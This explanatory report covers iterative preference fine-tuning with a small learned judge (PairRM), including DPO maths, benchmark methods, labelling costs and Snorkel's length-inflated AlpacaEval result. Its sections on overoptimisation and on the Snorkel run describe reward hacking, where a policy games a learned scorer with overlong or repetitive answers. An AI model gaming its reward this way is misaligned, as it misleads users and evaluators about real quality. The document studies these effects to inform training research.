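# Small Learned Preference Models as the Only Feedback in Iterative Fine-Tuning of Language Models

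## How a learned model takes the judge's place in preference training

Preference training usually comes after two other stages in making a chat assistant. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and then learns from example answers how to respond to requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, a judge compares two or more answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the winner. Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

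People cannot read every answer that a language model writes during training, so most developers collect a batch of comparisons between answers and fit a second model to them. This learned preference model predicts which answer people would choose, and it can be much smaller than the model being trained, called the policy. Some training runs use the preference model as their only feedback. Whether the policy then improves or only learns to exploit the preference model's mistakes depends on the details of the training loop.

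### One round of the loop

In each round, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a set, and the preference model ranks them. The prompt, the best answer (preferred) and the worst answer (rejected) form a preference pair. A training step then shifts the policy towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. The next round repeats the procedure with answers from the updated policy.

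Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, ran an early version of this approach at Meta on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained the policy on human comparisons for 10,000 prompts, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss computed directly from preference pairs. With a language model as referee, the trained policy beat an older OpenAI model in 50.2% of comparisons. They then had the policy write four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. A reward model, which is a learned preference model that scores each answer separately, picked the best and worst. Training on these pairs together with the original human ones raised the win rate to 53.6%.

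The second round needed no new human labels, but it used more prompts, which may account for part of the gain. Xu and colleagues restarted training from the supervised fine-tuned model for the second round. In what people now usually call iterative DPO, each round continues from the previous round's policy.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

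P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people would choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 give 73% again, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. It therefore offers no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

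To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over their comparisons, where r is the model's score for a response and σ is the logistic function. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when people chose A and 1.31 when they chose B, so a choice that contradicts the scores produces a larger correction.

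A pairwise preference model instead reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. PairRM, a small open ranker that several research groups have used as a judge, is one example. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists practical drawbacks of pairwise models. Ranking four answers takes six comparisons from a pairwise model but only four scores from a reward model, and ranking 25 answers takes 300 comparisons. The verdict can also depend on which answer appears first, even when developers shuffle the order during training.

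In return, the pairwise model can represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of people and three answers. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent on the other two pairs. If the groups are equal in size, the population prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2, each with probability 2/3. The population's preferences form a cycle, although no single group's do.

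A reward model cannot represent this cycle, since answer 2 would need a higher score than 1, 1 a higher score than 3, and 3 a higher score than 2. Its best fit gives all three the same score, which predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes the limit in terms of free parameters. A full table of preferences among n answers has n(n−1)/2 of them, while Bradley–Terry scores have only n−1. Small shifts in the population also have large effects. Munos and colleagues show that if one of the three groups becomes slightly rarer, the reward model scores one answer narrowly above the others, and a policy that maximises the score will then write only that answer.

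The problem remains with a pairwise model, because training still requires choosing one answer as the winner of the preference pair. In this example, each answer's average win probability against the other two is exactly one half, so the average doesn't identify a winner.

### What the training step optimises

Given a reward model, the standard aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

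The first term is the average score of the answers the policy writes. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference policy π₀, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

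The ideal policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, this multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A low β therefore makes the policy act on small differences in score, including those that are only errors of the reward model.

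Earlier pipelines approached this ideal through reinforcement learning, which is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut by running the formula backwards. If the scores determine the ideal policy, then the policy also determines the scores: r(A) equals β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes that term. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

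loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] ).

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. At the start both are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. β has the same role as before, since a larger value lets the loss fall with less movement away from the reference. Each correction is weighted by how badly the policy currently orders the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

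The original design of DPO needs no separate reward model because people have already labelled the pairs. In the iterative loop, a learned preference model labels them instead. The standard DPO loss uses only which of the two answers the model preferred, so a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one.

### Why fresh answers help

DPO can also run on a fixed dataset of answers that other models wrote. The loop instead uses on-policy answers, which are sampled from the current policy. The usual explanation is that training on a fixed dataset may correct faults the policy does not have and miss the ones it does. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adds that on-policy sampling helps most when the starting policy rarely writes the best answers.

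In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared on-policy and offline training on four preference datasets, using the same loss function for both. On-policy training generally gave better answers for the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher on all four datasets.

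The preference model is trained on the same comparisons that the fixed-dataset method uses directly, so its labels on new answers add no information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods should produce equally good policies under idealised conditions. Their summarisation experiments contradicted the theory. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, used a reward model to pick the top and bottom ones, and changed nothing else about DPO. This on-policy version clearly outperformed DPO on the fixed dataset, and it even improved a policy that had already been trained on the reward model's training comparisons.

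The explanation that held up best in tests by Swamy and colleagues is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task well from limited data, and the policy then needs to search only among behaviours that score well under a simple rule. If this is right, the reward model may not need to be large. Swamy and colleagues found support for this using best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model ranks first, without training the policy further. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size. However, they tested only summarisation, and summaries are short enough to check fairly easily.

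Fresh answers do not always win. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used PairRM to label both a fixed dataset and on-policy answers, which kept the judge constant. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a language model as referee:

| Policy | Before training | One round on fixed answers | One round on on-policy answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
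| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (supervised fine-tuned only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr initially learned more from fixed answers, but this reversed after one round of training on them. A second round on its own answers took it to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on the fixed ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy first needs varied examples from outside and only later benefits from having its own answers ranked. One possible reason is that a weak policy writes too few good answers for any judge to find.

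The better source of answers also depends on the task. In the experiments of *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy DPO did better in mathematics and coding, while DPO on other models' answers did better by about three percentage points in creative writing and personal recommendations. Using a different model's answers can still reduce the gains from training. When *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter one, the gains shrank to at most 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative.

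### The possible judges

Either a person or a model can rank the answers in the loop. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a label cost about $0.67 from a person and about $0.06 from a large language model. Prices have changed since, but the gap helps explain why developers looked for substitutes for human judges.

| Judge | Cost of each new label | What training depends on |
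|---|---|---|
| People | High, and slow | Annotators' attention, consistency and values |
| A stronger language model | Moderate; a call to a large model | Access to that model, and its biases |
| The policy itself | An extra run of the policy | Its ability to recognise answers better than its usual ones |
| A small learned preference model | Very low once it exists | The comparisons behind it, and how well they cover new answers |
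| An answer key or automatic test | Often very low | Tasks with answers that a program can check |

The cheaper judges can work well. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation tests, human raters preferred the trained policy to its supervised starting point 71% of the time when a much larger model supplied the labels, and 68% when the labelling model was the same size as the policy. On helpful dialogue, using the starting policy itself as the judge still produced a better policy. In mathematics and code, answer keys avoid a learned judge's errors, but Liu and colleagues point out that these keys measure only a narrow part of quality and leave out tone, safety and helpfulness.

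A learned preference model is the sole signal when no human, stronger model or answer key judges the policy's answers during training. This definition covers only the training loop, so people or GPT-4 may have supplied every comparison used to train the preference model, and a stronger model may grade the finished policy. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another. When those labels come from a stronger model, its judgement still shapes the policy, but indirectly and at a fixed cost. Xu and colleagues' run also meets the definition because only the reward model judged the policy's new answers, although human comparisons of older answers continued to enter the training loss directly.

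In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of a policy's behaviour while the policy acted in its environment and a reward model learned from their choices. Language-model developers later tended to collect human comparisons in batches and train the policy against the resulting reward model. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the human labels with a language model's. The model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a list of about ten written principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. One preference model learned from both sets of labels and provided the reward. Bai and colleagues noted that ordinary training from human feedback was already a step in this direction, because its reward came from a model and not directly from people. Using a preference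 model as the only feedback across several rounds goes further, because it leaves out the fresh human comparisons that could correct that model as the policy changes.

### When the score stops tracking quality

The learned score only approximates what people want, and training optimises it strongly. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting errors in the preference model. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, very long or stylistically exaggerated answers as typical examples.

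A preference model that is accurate on average can still train a policy to produce bad answers. Suppose it greatly overrates a kind of answer that the starting policy produces once in a thousand attempts. This fault will barely affect the preference model's score on a test of ordinary answers. During iterative training, however, the preference model keeps ranking that kind of answer above the others, so each round makes it more common. Best-of-n sampling carries a similar risk, because a larger n makes it more likely that the samples include an overrated answer.

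As the policy changes over repeated rounds, its answers look less and less like those the preference model learned from, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. The KL penalty slows this drift. But if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the penalty limits only how far the policy moves within a round, and its total distance from the starting model can keep growing. Tang and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, in all four of their datasets and with both on-policy and fixed-dataset training.

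### What the benchmarks measure

The preference model's scores during training can be misleading, so researchers test the finished policy with a different judge. Much of the evidence on small preference models comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which all usually use a GPT-4-class language model as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often the judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. Early versions were biased toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. For each model, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model's identity and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation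 with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

Length still has some influence on the corrected measure. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the same model scored from 23% to 29% on it, depending only on how long its instructions told it to make its answers. A difference of two or three points between training methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless their answers are of similar length.

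MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversations, and the judge typically scores each answer out of ten. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Agreement was higher when the two models differed clearly in quality, so 85% is too high an estimate for models of similar quality, such as those from two rounds of the same training run.

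Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from real users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at $20 per evaluation. Like the correlation for AlpacaEval 2.0, this figure is based on rankings of many different models. It is weaker evidence about a policy trained with a preference model that learned from GPT-4's labels, because that training favours the same features that a GPT-4-class judge rewards in the test.

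## PairRM: a 0.4-billion-parameter ranker and the labels behind it

PairRM provided the only feedback in the best-known experiments of this kind, including those of Snorkel AI and the Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) project. It was developed from PairRanker, a small ranker that Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced in *LLM-Blender* to pick the best answer from 11 open-source language models. They sent each question to all 11 because even the most successful model came first on only 21% of questions. They trained PairRanker to predict which of two answers was closer to a reference answer. In November 2023, according to the notes for their software package *llm-blender 0.0.2* (2024), they released PairRM, a version further trained on preference data.

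### How PairRM ranks answers

PairRM starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model of about 0.4 billion parameters that processes text but does not generate it. PairRM's weights fill a 1.74-gigabyte file in LLM-Blender's *PairRM* repository, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Its input is one sequence containing the prompt, the first answer and the second answer, each preceded by a marker. Every part of the sequence can influence how the network represents every other part, so the network can compare the two answers in detail before scoring either.

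Jiang and colleagues expected this to help most when two competent models write answers that differ only slightly. In their tests, PairRanker's rankings correlated with ChatGPT's at 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the best ranker that scored answers separately.

The network outputs a relative score that is positive if the first answer looks better and negative if the second does. The function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula turns this score into a probability. In sample code on the LLM-Blender project's Hugging Face page, PairRM compares a friendly greeting with an obscene insult as replies to "hello!". The relative score is 1.90, and σ(1.90) is about 0.87, which is low for such an easy case. The published training loss for PairRanker applies σ to each answer's score separately, so it does not directly train the difference between the scores to match how often people prefer one answer. These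 probabilities are safer to read as a measure of strength of preference than as forecasts.

To rank several answers, the default method compares every pair in both orders, because swapping the answers can change the result. Five answers make ten pairs, so they take 20 runs of the network. The method then ranks the answers by the sum of their relative scores against all the others, which gives the same ranking as the average.

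Averaging lets wide margins outweigh narrow ones. Suppose answer A beats both B and C by 0.2, while B beats C by 3. A's average is 0.2 and B's is 1.4, so B ranks first even though A beat it directly. Jiang and colleagues also tried counting wins, which would put A first here, but averaging worked better in their experiments. Another method uses fewer comparisons, four for five answers, by keeping the winner of each comparison and testing it against the next answer. But it finds only the best answer, and a preference pair also needs a bad one.

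PairRM reads at most 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limits are 1,224 for the prompt and 412, or roughly 300 English words, for each of the two answers. The sample code lets the answers use any tokens the prompt doesn't need, so with a 100-token prompt, each answer can have 974. The code cuts off anything longer, so a mistake near the end of a long answer may have no effect on its rank.

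### How accurate it is

The model card from LLM-Blender reports how often PairRM agrees with the labels in three test sets:

| Test set | PairRM (0.4B) | UltraRM (13B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto-J pairs, covering eight kinds of task | 59.05% | 59.85% | 61.9% |
| MT-Bench human judgements | 59% | 56% | 63.87% |
| HHH, on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | 84.62% | 83.71% | 88.69% |

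Random guessing scores 34% on the MT-Bench judgements, apparently because a tie is a third possible result. PairRM's advantage over guessing is therefore about five-sixths of GPT-4's. Counting ties would also help explain why GPT-4 scores far below the 85% agreement reported for comparisons without them. On the Auto-J pairs, PairRM comes close to GPT-4 in most categories but trails it by 11 points on code.

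PairRM did much worse on a later test. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) collected pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason people had verified, such as a bug or factual error in the other. PairRM scored 59.2% overall, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.0% for the best open model of the time, which had 8 billion parameters.

| RewardBench section | What the judge must recognise | PairRM |
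|---|---|---:|
| Chat | The better of two answers, usually of clearly different quality | 90.2% |
| Chat Hard | An answer to the actual question, against a polished answer to a similar one | 52.2% |
| Safety | When to refuse a dangerous request, and when a request only sounds dangerous | 40.1% |
| Reasoning | Correct mathematics or code, against a version with errors | 49.0% |
| Prior Sets | The preferred answer in older preference datasets | 69.6% |

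The 69.6% on older datasets is a strong result. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for two of the main ones at 60% to 70%, because the human annotators disagreed. PairRM had also trained on data from the same collections. But its results on reasoning and the harder chat questions were close to chance, and on safety it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

These scores suggest that PairRM can steer a policy towards answers that look thorough and helpful in ordinary chat. But if a policy writes five solutions to a mathematics problem and only one is correct, PairRM may well rank a wrong one first. A chat benchmark scored by a GPT-4-class judge may not reveal this problem, since PairRM does well on most of the benchmark's prompts.

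### Small reward models since PairRM

By 2025, reward models nearly as small as PairRM were much better at judging responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. The table gives PairRM's RewardBench average without the older datasets, 57.9%, because later comparisons usually leave them out.

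| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PairRM (2023) | 0.4B | 57.9 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 0.6B | 85.2 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.7B | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, largest Qwen version | 8B | 93.7 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (2024) | 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | not public | 86.7 | 70.4 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o on the seven-benchmark average and nearly matches the older 27-billion-parameter model, despite trailing that model by nine points on RewardBench. RewardBench alone is therefore a poor guide to how these models compare.

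Human votes from Chatbot Arena show similar progress. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that an earlier 1.8-billion-parameter reward model scored 57.2% on the harder prompts, below the 59.8% of NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that presumably just picks the longer answer. On what appears to be the same test, the smallest Skywork model scored 65.3% and GPT-4o 67.7%.

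The Skywork models score each answer separately, so a small judge can be good without comparing answers side by side, as PairRM does. They start from newer language models and were trained on 26 million preference pairs, and the published scores don't separate the effects of these two advantages. Annotators checked some of the labels using search engines and language models. Strong language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked cases as examples. A second stage expanded the dataset without further human labels. The newer small judges therefore depend on stronger models at least as much as PairRM does.

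### Who supplied PairRM's labels

LLM-Blender describes all six of PairRM's training datasets as human-preference data, but people supplied the preferences in only four.

| Dataset | Answers compared | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation feedback | Summaries | Human annotators |
| OpenAI WebGPT comparisons | Answers to questions, written with web search | Human annotators |
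| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chat replies, for helpfulness and harmlessness | Crowdworkers |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Replies from two chat models | Visitors to the site |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J pairs | Machine-written replies | Probably which model wrote the reply |
| UltraFeedback | Replies from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 |

The Arena data consists of 33,000 conversations with votes from April to June 2023, according to LMSYS (2023), the group that ran the site. These voters asked their own questions, so they may have had different priorities from annotators following written guidelines.

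The synthetic dataset is harder to trace because LLM-Blender's two model cards list different datasets by the same contributor. The version in the table also appears in OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, which describes judges from an open-source chat project. One of these judges, which uses the same DeBERTa network as PairRM, has an accuracy of 99.88% on the synthetic pairs but only 61.57% on WebGPT, according to PromptLayer's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* page. Human preferences are rarely as predictable as those in the synthetic pairs. The most likely explanation is that a stronger model wrote every preferred answer and a weaker one wrote every rejected answer, so the judge only needs to recognise the weaker model's style.

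The OpenAssistant judge also gives a rough idea of what PairRM gained from its wider training data. Without training on UltraFeedback or the Arena votes, it scored 54.3% on RewardBench, five points below PairRM. But it scored 75.1% on safety, compared with 40.1% for PairRM. The two models also process answers differently, so the training data may not explain either gap.

### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback matters most because of its size. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) count 340,025 preference pairs in *UltraFeedback*, compared with 118,263 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 92,858 in the summarisation data and 19,578 in WebGPT. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so if PairRM trained on every available pair, roughly half of its labels came from GPT-4.

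To build the dataset, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources, including conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. For each prompt they drew four models at random from the pool of 17, which ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 then read the four answers together, sometimes including its own, and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for every score. The average of the four scores is an answer's overall rating, and the answer with the higher rating in a pair is the preferred one.

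Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three students on 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, so GPT-4 could have replaced one of them with little loss in ordinary chat. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4 differed more from the students, and the correct answers worked out by an expert were closer to the students' votes than to GPT-4's.

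A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 66.8% on four human preference datasets. Adding several human datasets to its training raised the average to 71.0%, but most of the gain came on test sets closely related to the added data. On WebGPT, which neither version was trained on, the two scored 65.1% and 65.2%. Most of the ability that carried over to new kinds of questions therefore seems to have come from GPT-4's labels.

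Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations. That could have contributed to PairRM's poor safety score, although the Anthropic data does cover harmlessness.

### What the loop avoids and what it inherits

A training run with PairRM as its sole signal needs no new labels, but it relies on earlier work at almost every step.

| Part of the run | What the loop avoids | What it inherits |
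|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | New labels from people or GPT-4 | Human votes and GPT-4 scores, mostly from 2023 or earlier |
| Writing answers | Examples from a stronger model | A policy that has usually had instruction tuning already |
| Choosing prompts | Writing new ones | Curated collections such as UltraFeedback's |
| Paying for comparisons | A fee for each one | The money others spent on the original labels |
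| Testing the result | Nothing, since testing is outside the loop | Benchmarks with a GPT-4-class judge |

PairRM was trained on GPT-4's judgements of answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. If a fine-tuning run reuses those prompts, PairRM will probably rank the new answers more reliably than it would rank answers to unfamiliar prompts.

GPT-4 influences both PairRM's training labels and the benchmark scores, so human ratings of the finished policy would be a useful check on any gain. Repeating the fine-tuning with a version of PairRM trained without UltraFeedback would show how much the gains depend on GPT-4.

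PairRM's rankings are also fixed by its training. Changing them means collecting new comparisons and training it again, whereas a developer who uses a stronger model as the judge can later switch to a better one or change the written criteria.

### What each judge would cost

A developer who wants to rank five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, about the scale of the Snorkel and SPPO runs, has 300,000 answers, which form 600,000 pairs. The estimates below use UltraFeedback's average lengths of 185 tokens for a prompt and 305 for an answer. The fees per comparison are 2023 estimates by Lee and colleagues, and the other prices and the processing speeds are round assumptions.

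| Judge | Assumptions | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People | $0.67 per comparison; all pairs once | 600,000 comparisons | $402,000 |
| Stronger model, one pair at a time | $0.06 per comparison; all pairs once | 600,000 comparisons | $36,000 |
| Stronger model, five answers at once | $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written | 60,000 calls | $1,040 |
| The policy itself (8B), five answers at once | 10,000 tokens read or 2,000 written per second | 9.6 GPU-hours | $19 |
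| PairRM | All pairs in both orders; 50 pairs per second | 6.7 GPU-hours | $13 |
| Reward model of PairRM's size | One run per answer; same tokens per second as PairRM | 1 GPU-hour | $2 |
| Answer key | 0.1 seconds per check; $0.05 per processor-hour | 8.3 processor-hours | $0.42 |

The estimates assume that a GPU, the specialised processor that runs these models, rents for $2 an hour. In the rows where a language model reads five answers at once, each call includes 500 tokens of grading instructions and produces 143 tokens of comment per answer, the average length of GPT-4's critiques in UltraFeedback. The answer key could not rank the answers to most prompts in a chat dataset.

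People could do less work than the table assumes, because a preference pair needs only the best and worst answers. Six well-chosen comparisons are enough to find both among five answers if the judgements are consistent. That would reduce the cost of human judgements to about $241,000, still far more than any alternative.

PairRM saves only about $1,000 compared with a stronger model that reads all five answers in one call. Generating the answers would take nearly 13 GPU-hours at 2,000 tokens per second and cost about $25, which is more than it would cost to rank them with PairRM. A company training a chat assistant would hardly notice the $1,000 saving, and a better judge could easily be worth the money. The saving matters more to a small research group that repeats the experiment dozens of times.

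PairRM's advantage shrinks as the number of answers grows. With 25 answers per prompt, comparing every pair in both orders would take 200 GPU-hours and cost $400, while a reward model of the same size would take about five and cost $10.

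## Snorkel's iterative DPO: a high score and a length bias

In January 2024 Snorkel AI, a company that sells software for labelling training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for three rounds with PairRM as the only feedback. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 doubled, which put it third on the public leaderboard. It came second, behind GPT-4 Turbo, when PairRM also picked the best of 16 answers to each question. But the answers had grown much longer, and a later correction for length removed about two-fifths of the gain.

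Snorkel AI (2024) presented the result as a demonstration for its customers. A business would use its experts' knowledge to build a specialised reward model, which could then rank as many answers as training needed without further manual labelling. The demonstration could use PairRM instead because AlpacaEval tests general instructions.

### The recipe

Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, the public page for the finished model, describes the loop:

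1. Start from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model that already follows instructions.
2. Take about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and ignore the answers that come with them.
3. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy.
4. Rank the five with PairRM and pair the top answer with the bottom one.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.
6. Repeat with the updated policy and the next 20,000 prompts, for three rounds in all.

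The run used each of about 60,000 prompts once and produced about 300,000 answers. DPO trained on two of every five. Each round used the latest policy as the reference in the DPO loss, so nothing kept the final model close to the original Mistral.

Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) explains why the company chose DPO. In its earlier experiments with reinforcement learning, the training loss sometimes exploded and the model became very repetitive, whereas DPO was more stable and cheaper to run. Sampling from the policy also let training reinforce habits that nobody had written into a dataset. If the model happened to thank the user and the ranker favoured that answer, thanking the user could become more common. Long answers can become more common in the same way.

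### How much of the gain survives a length correction

| System | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 14.72% | 17.11% | 1,676 |
| Mistral, best of 16 by PairRM | 17.94% | 22.45% | 1,529 |
| Snorkel's trained model | 30.22% | 26.39% | 2,736 |
| Snorkel's trained model, best of 16 by PairRM | 34.86% | 29.97% | 2,616 |

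Training made the average answer 63% longer. Correcting for length lowers the trained model's score. It also raises the original Mistral's score, because Mistral's answers were shorter than the reference answers, which average 2,049 characters. The gain from training therefore shrinks from 15.5 points to 9.3.

The regression behind the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* has three terms. With a fixed reference model, it simplifies to

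P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ ).

Here θ is the model's overall strength against the reference, d is the length difference between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects this model's results. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ, and how strongly difficulty affects this model, ψ. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, making a very long answer even longer changes little.

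AlpacaEval removes the effect of length by setting d to zero for all 805 instructions. If θ is −1, φ is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than the reference has a 37% chance of winning, compared with 27% when the lengths are equal.

Snorkel AI had itself asked for a correction in an issue on AlpacaEval's GitHub page. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* thanks Viet Hoang Tran Duong, apparently the Snorkel engineer Hoang Tran, for suggesting a length-balanced win rate. This metric averages the win rate on answers longer than the reference with the win rate on shorter ones. It is unstable when either group is small, which people can exploit. In one test, the benchmark's developers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the strong ones whole. This added 40.8 points to the length-balanced score but only 8.5 to a regression-based one,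 so they adopted the regression. By April 2024, Snorkel's model had fallen to 12th place, partly because of newer competitors.

When the benchmark's developers asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. However, the regression can estimate how length affects a model's results only if the model gives both short and long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the reference, the corrected score is an extrapolation.

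Other tests of Snorkel's model gave mixed results. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 12.6% to 20.7%, but its MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 7.51 to 7.58. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 41.93% to 36.77%. This decline is consistent with PairRM's near-chance results on reasoning.

### Why the answers grew longer

Snorkel AI's explanation is that PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge both favoured longer answers. Training on PairRM's preferences made the policy's answers longer, and the benchmark then gave those longer answers higher scores.

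The data supports a shared preference for longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured answer lengths in several preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, which supplied many of PairRM's training labels, the preferred answers average 198 words and the others 175. In a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, the averages are 192 and 160, so people also tended to choose the longer answer. The gap is widest in AlpacaEval's judgements, at 325 words against 239.

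The leaderboard also suggests a length bias. Three of its top 15 entries in March 2024 had PairRM in their names, and each fell eight places when the length correction was introduced. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, gained 11.4 points.

However, PairRM's best-of-16 choices were slightly shorter on average than ordinary answers, both before and after training. Choosing among Mistral's answers this way, without any training, raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points. PairRM's rankings therefore carried useful information beyond length. Its preference for long answers may have been weak on any one prompt but built up over three rounds. DPO may have added to the growth in length, since models trained with it tend to become verbose, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*.

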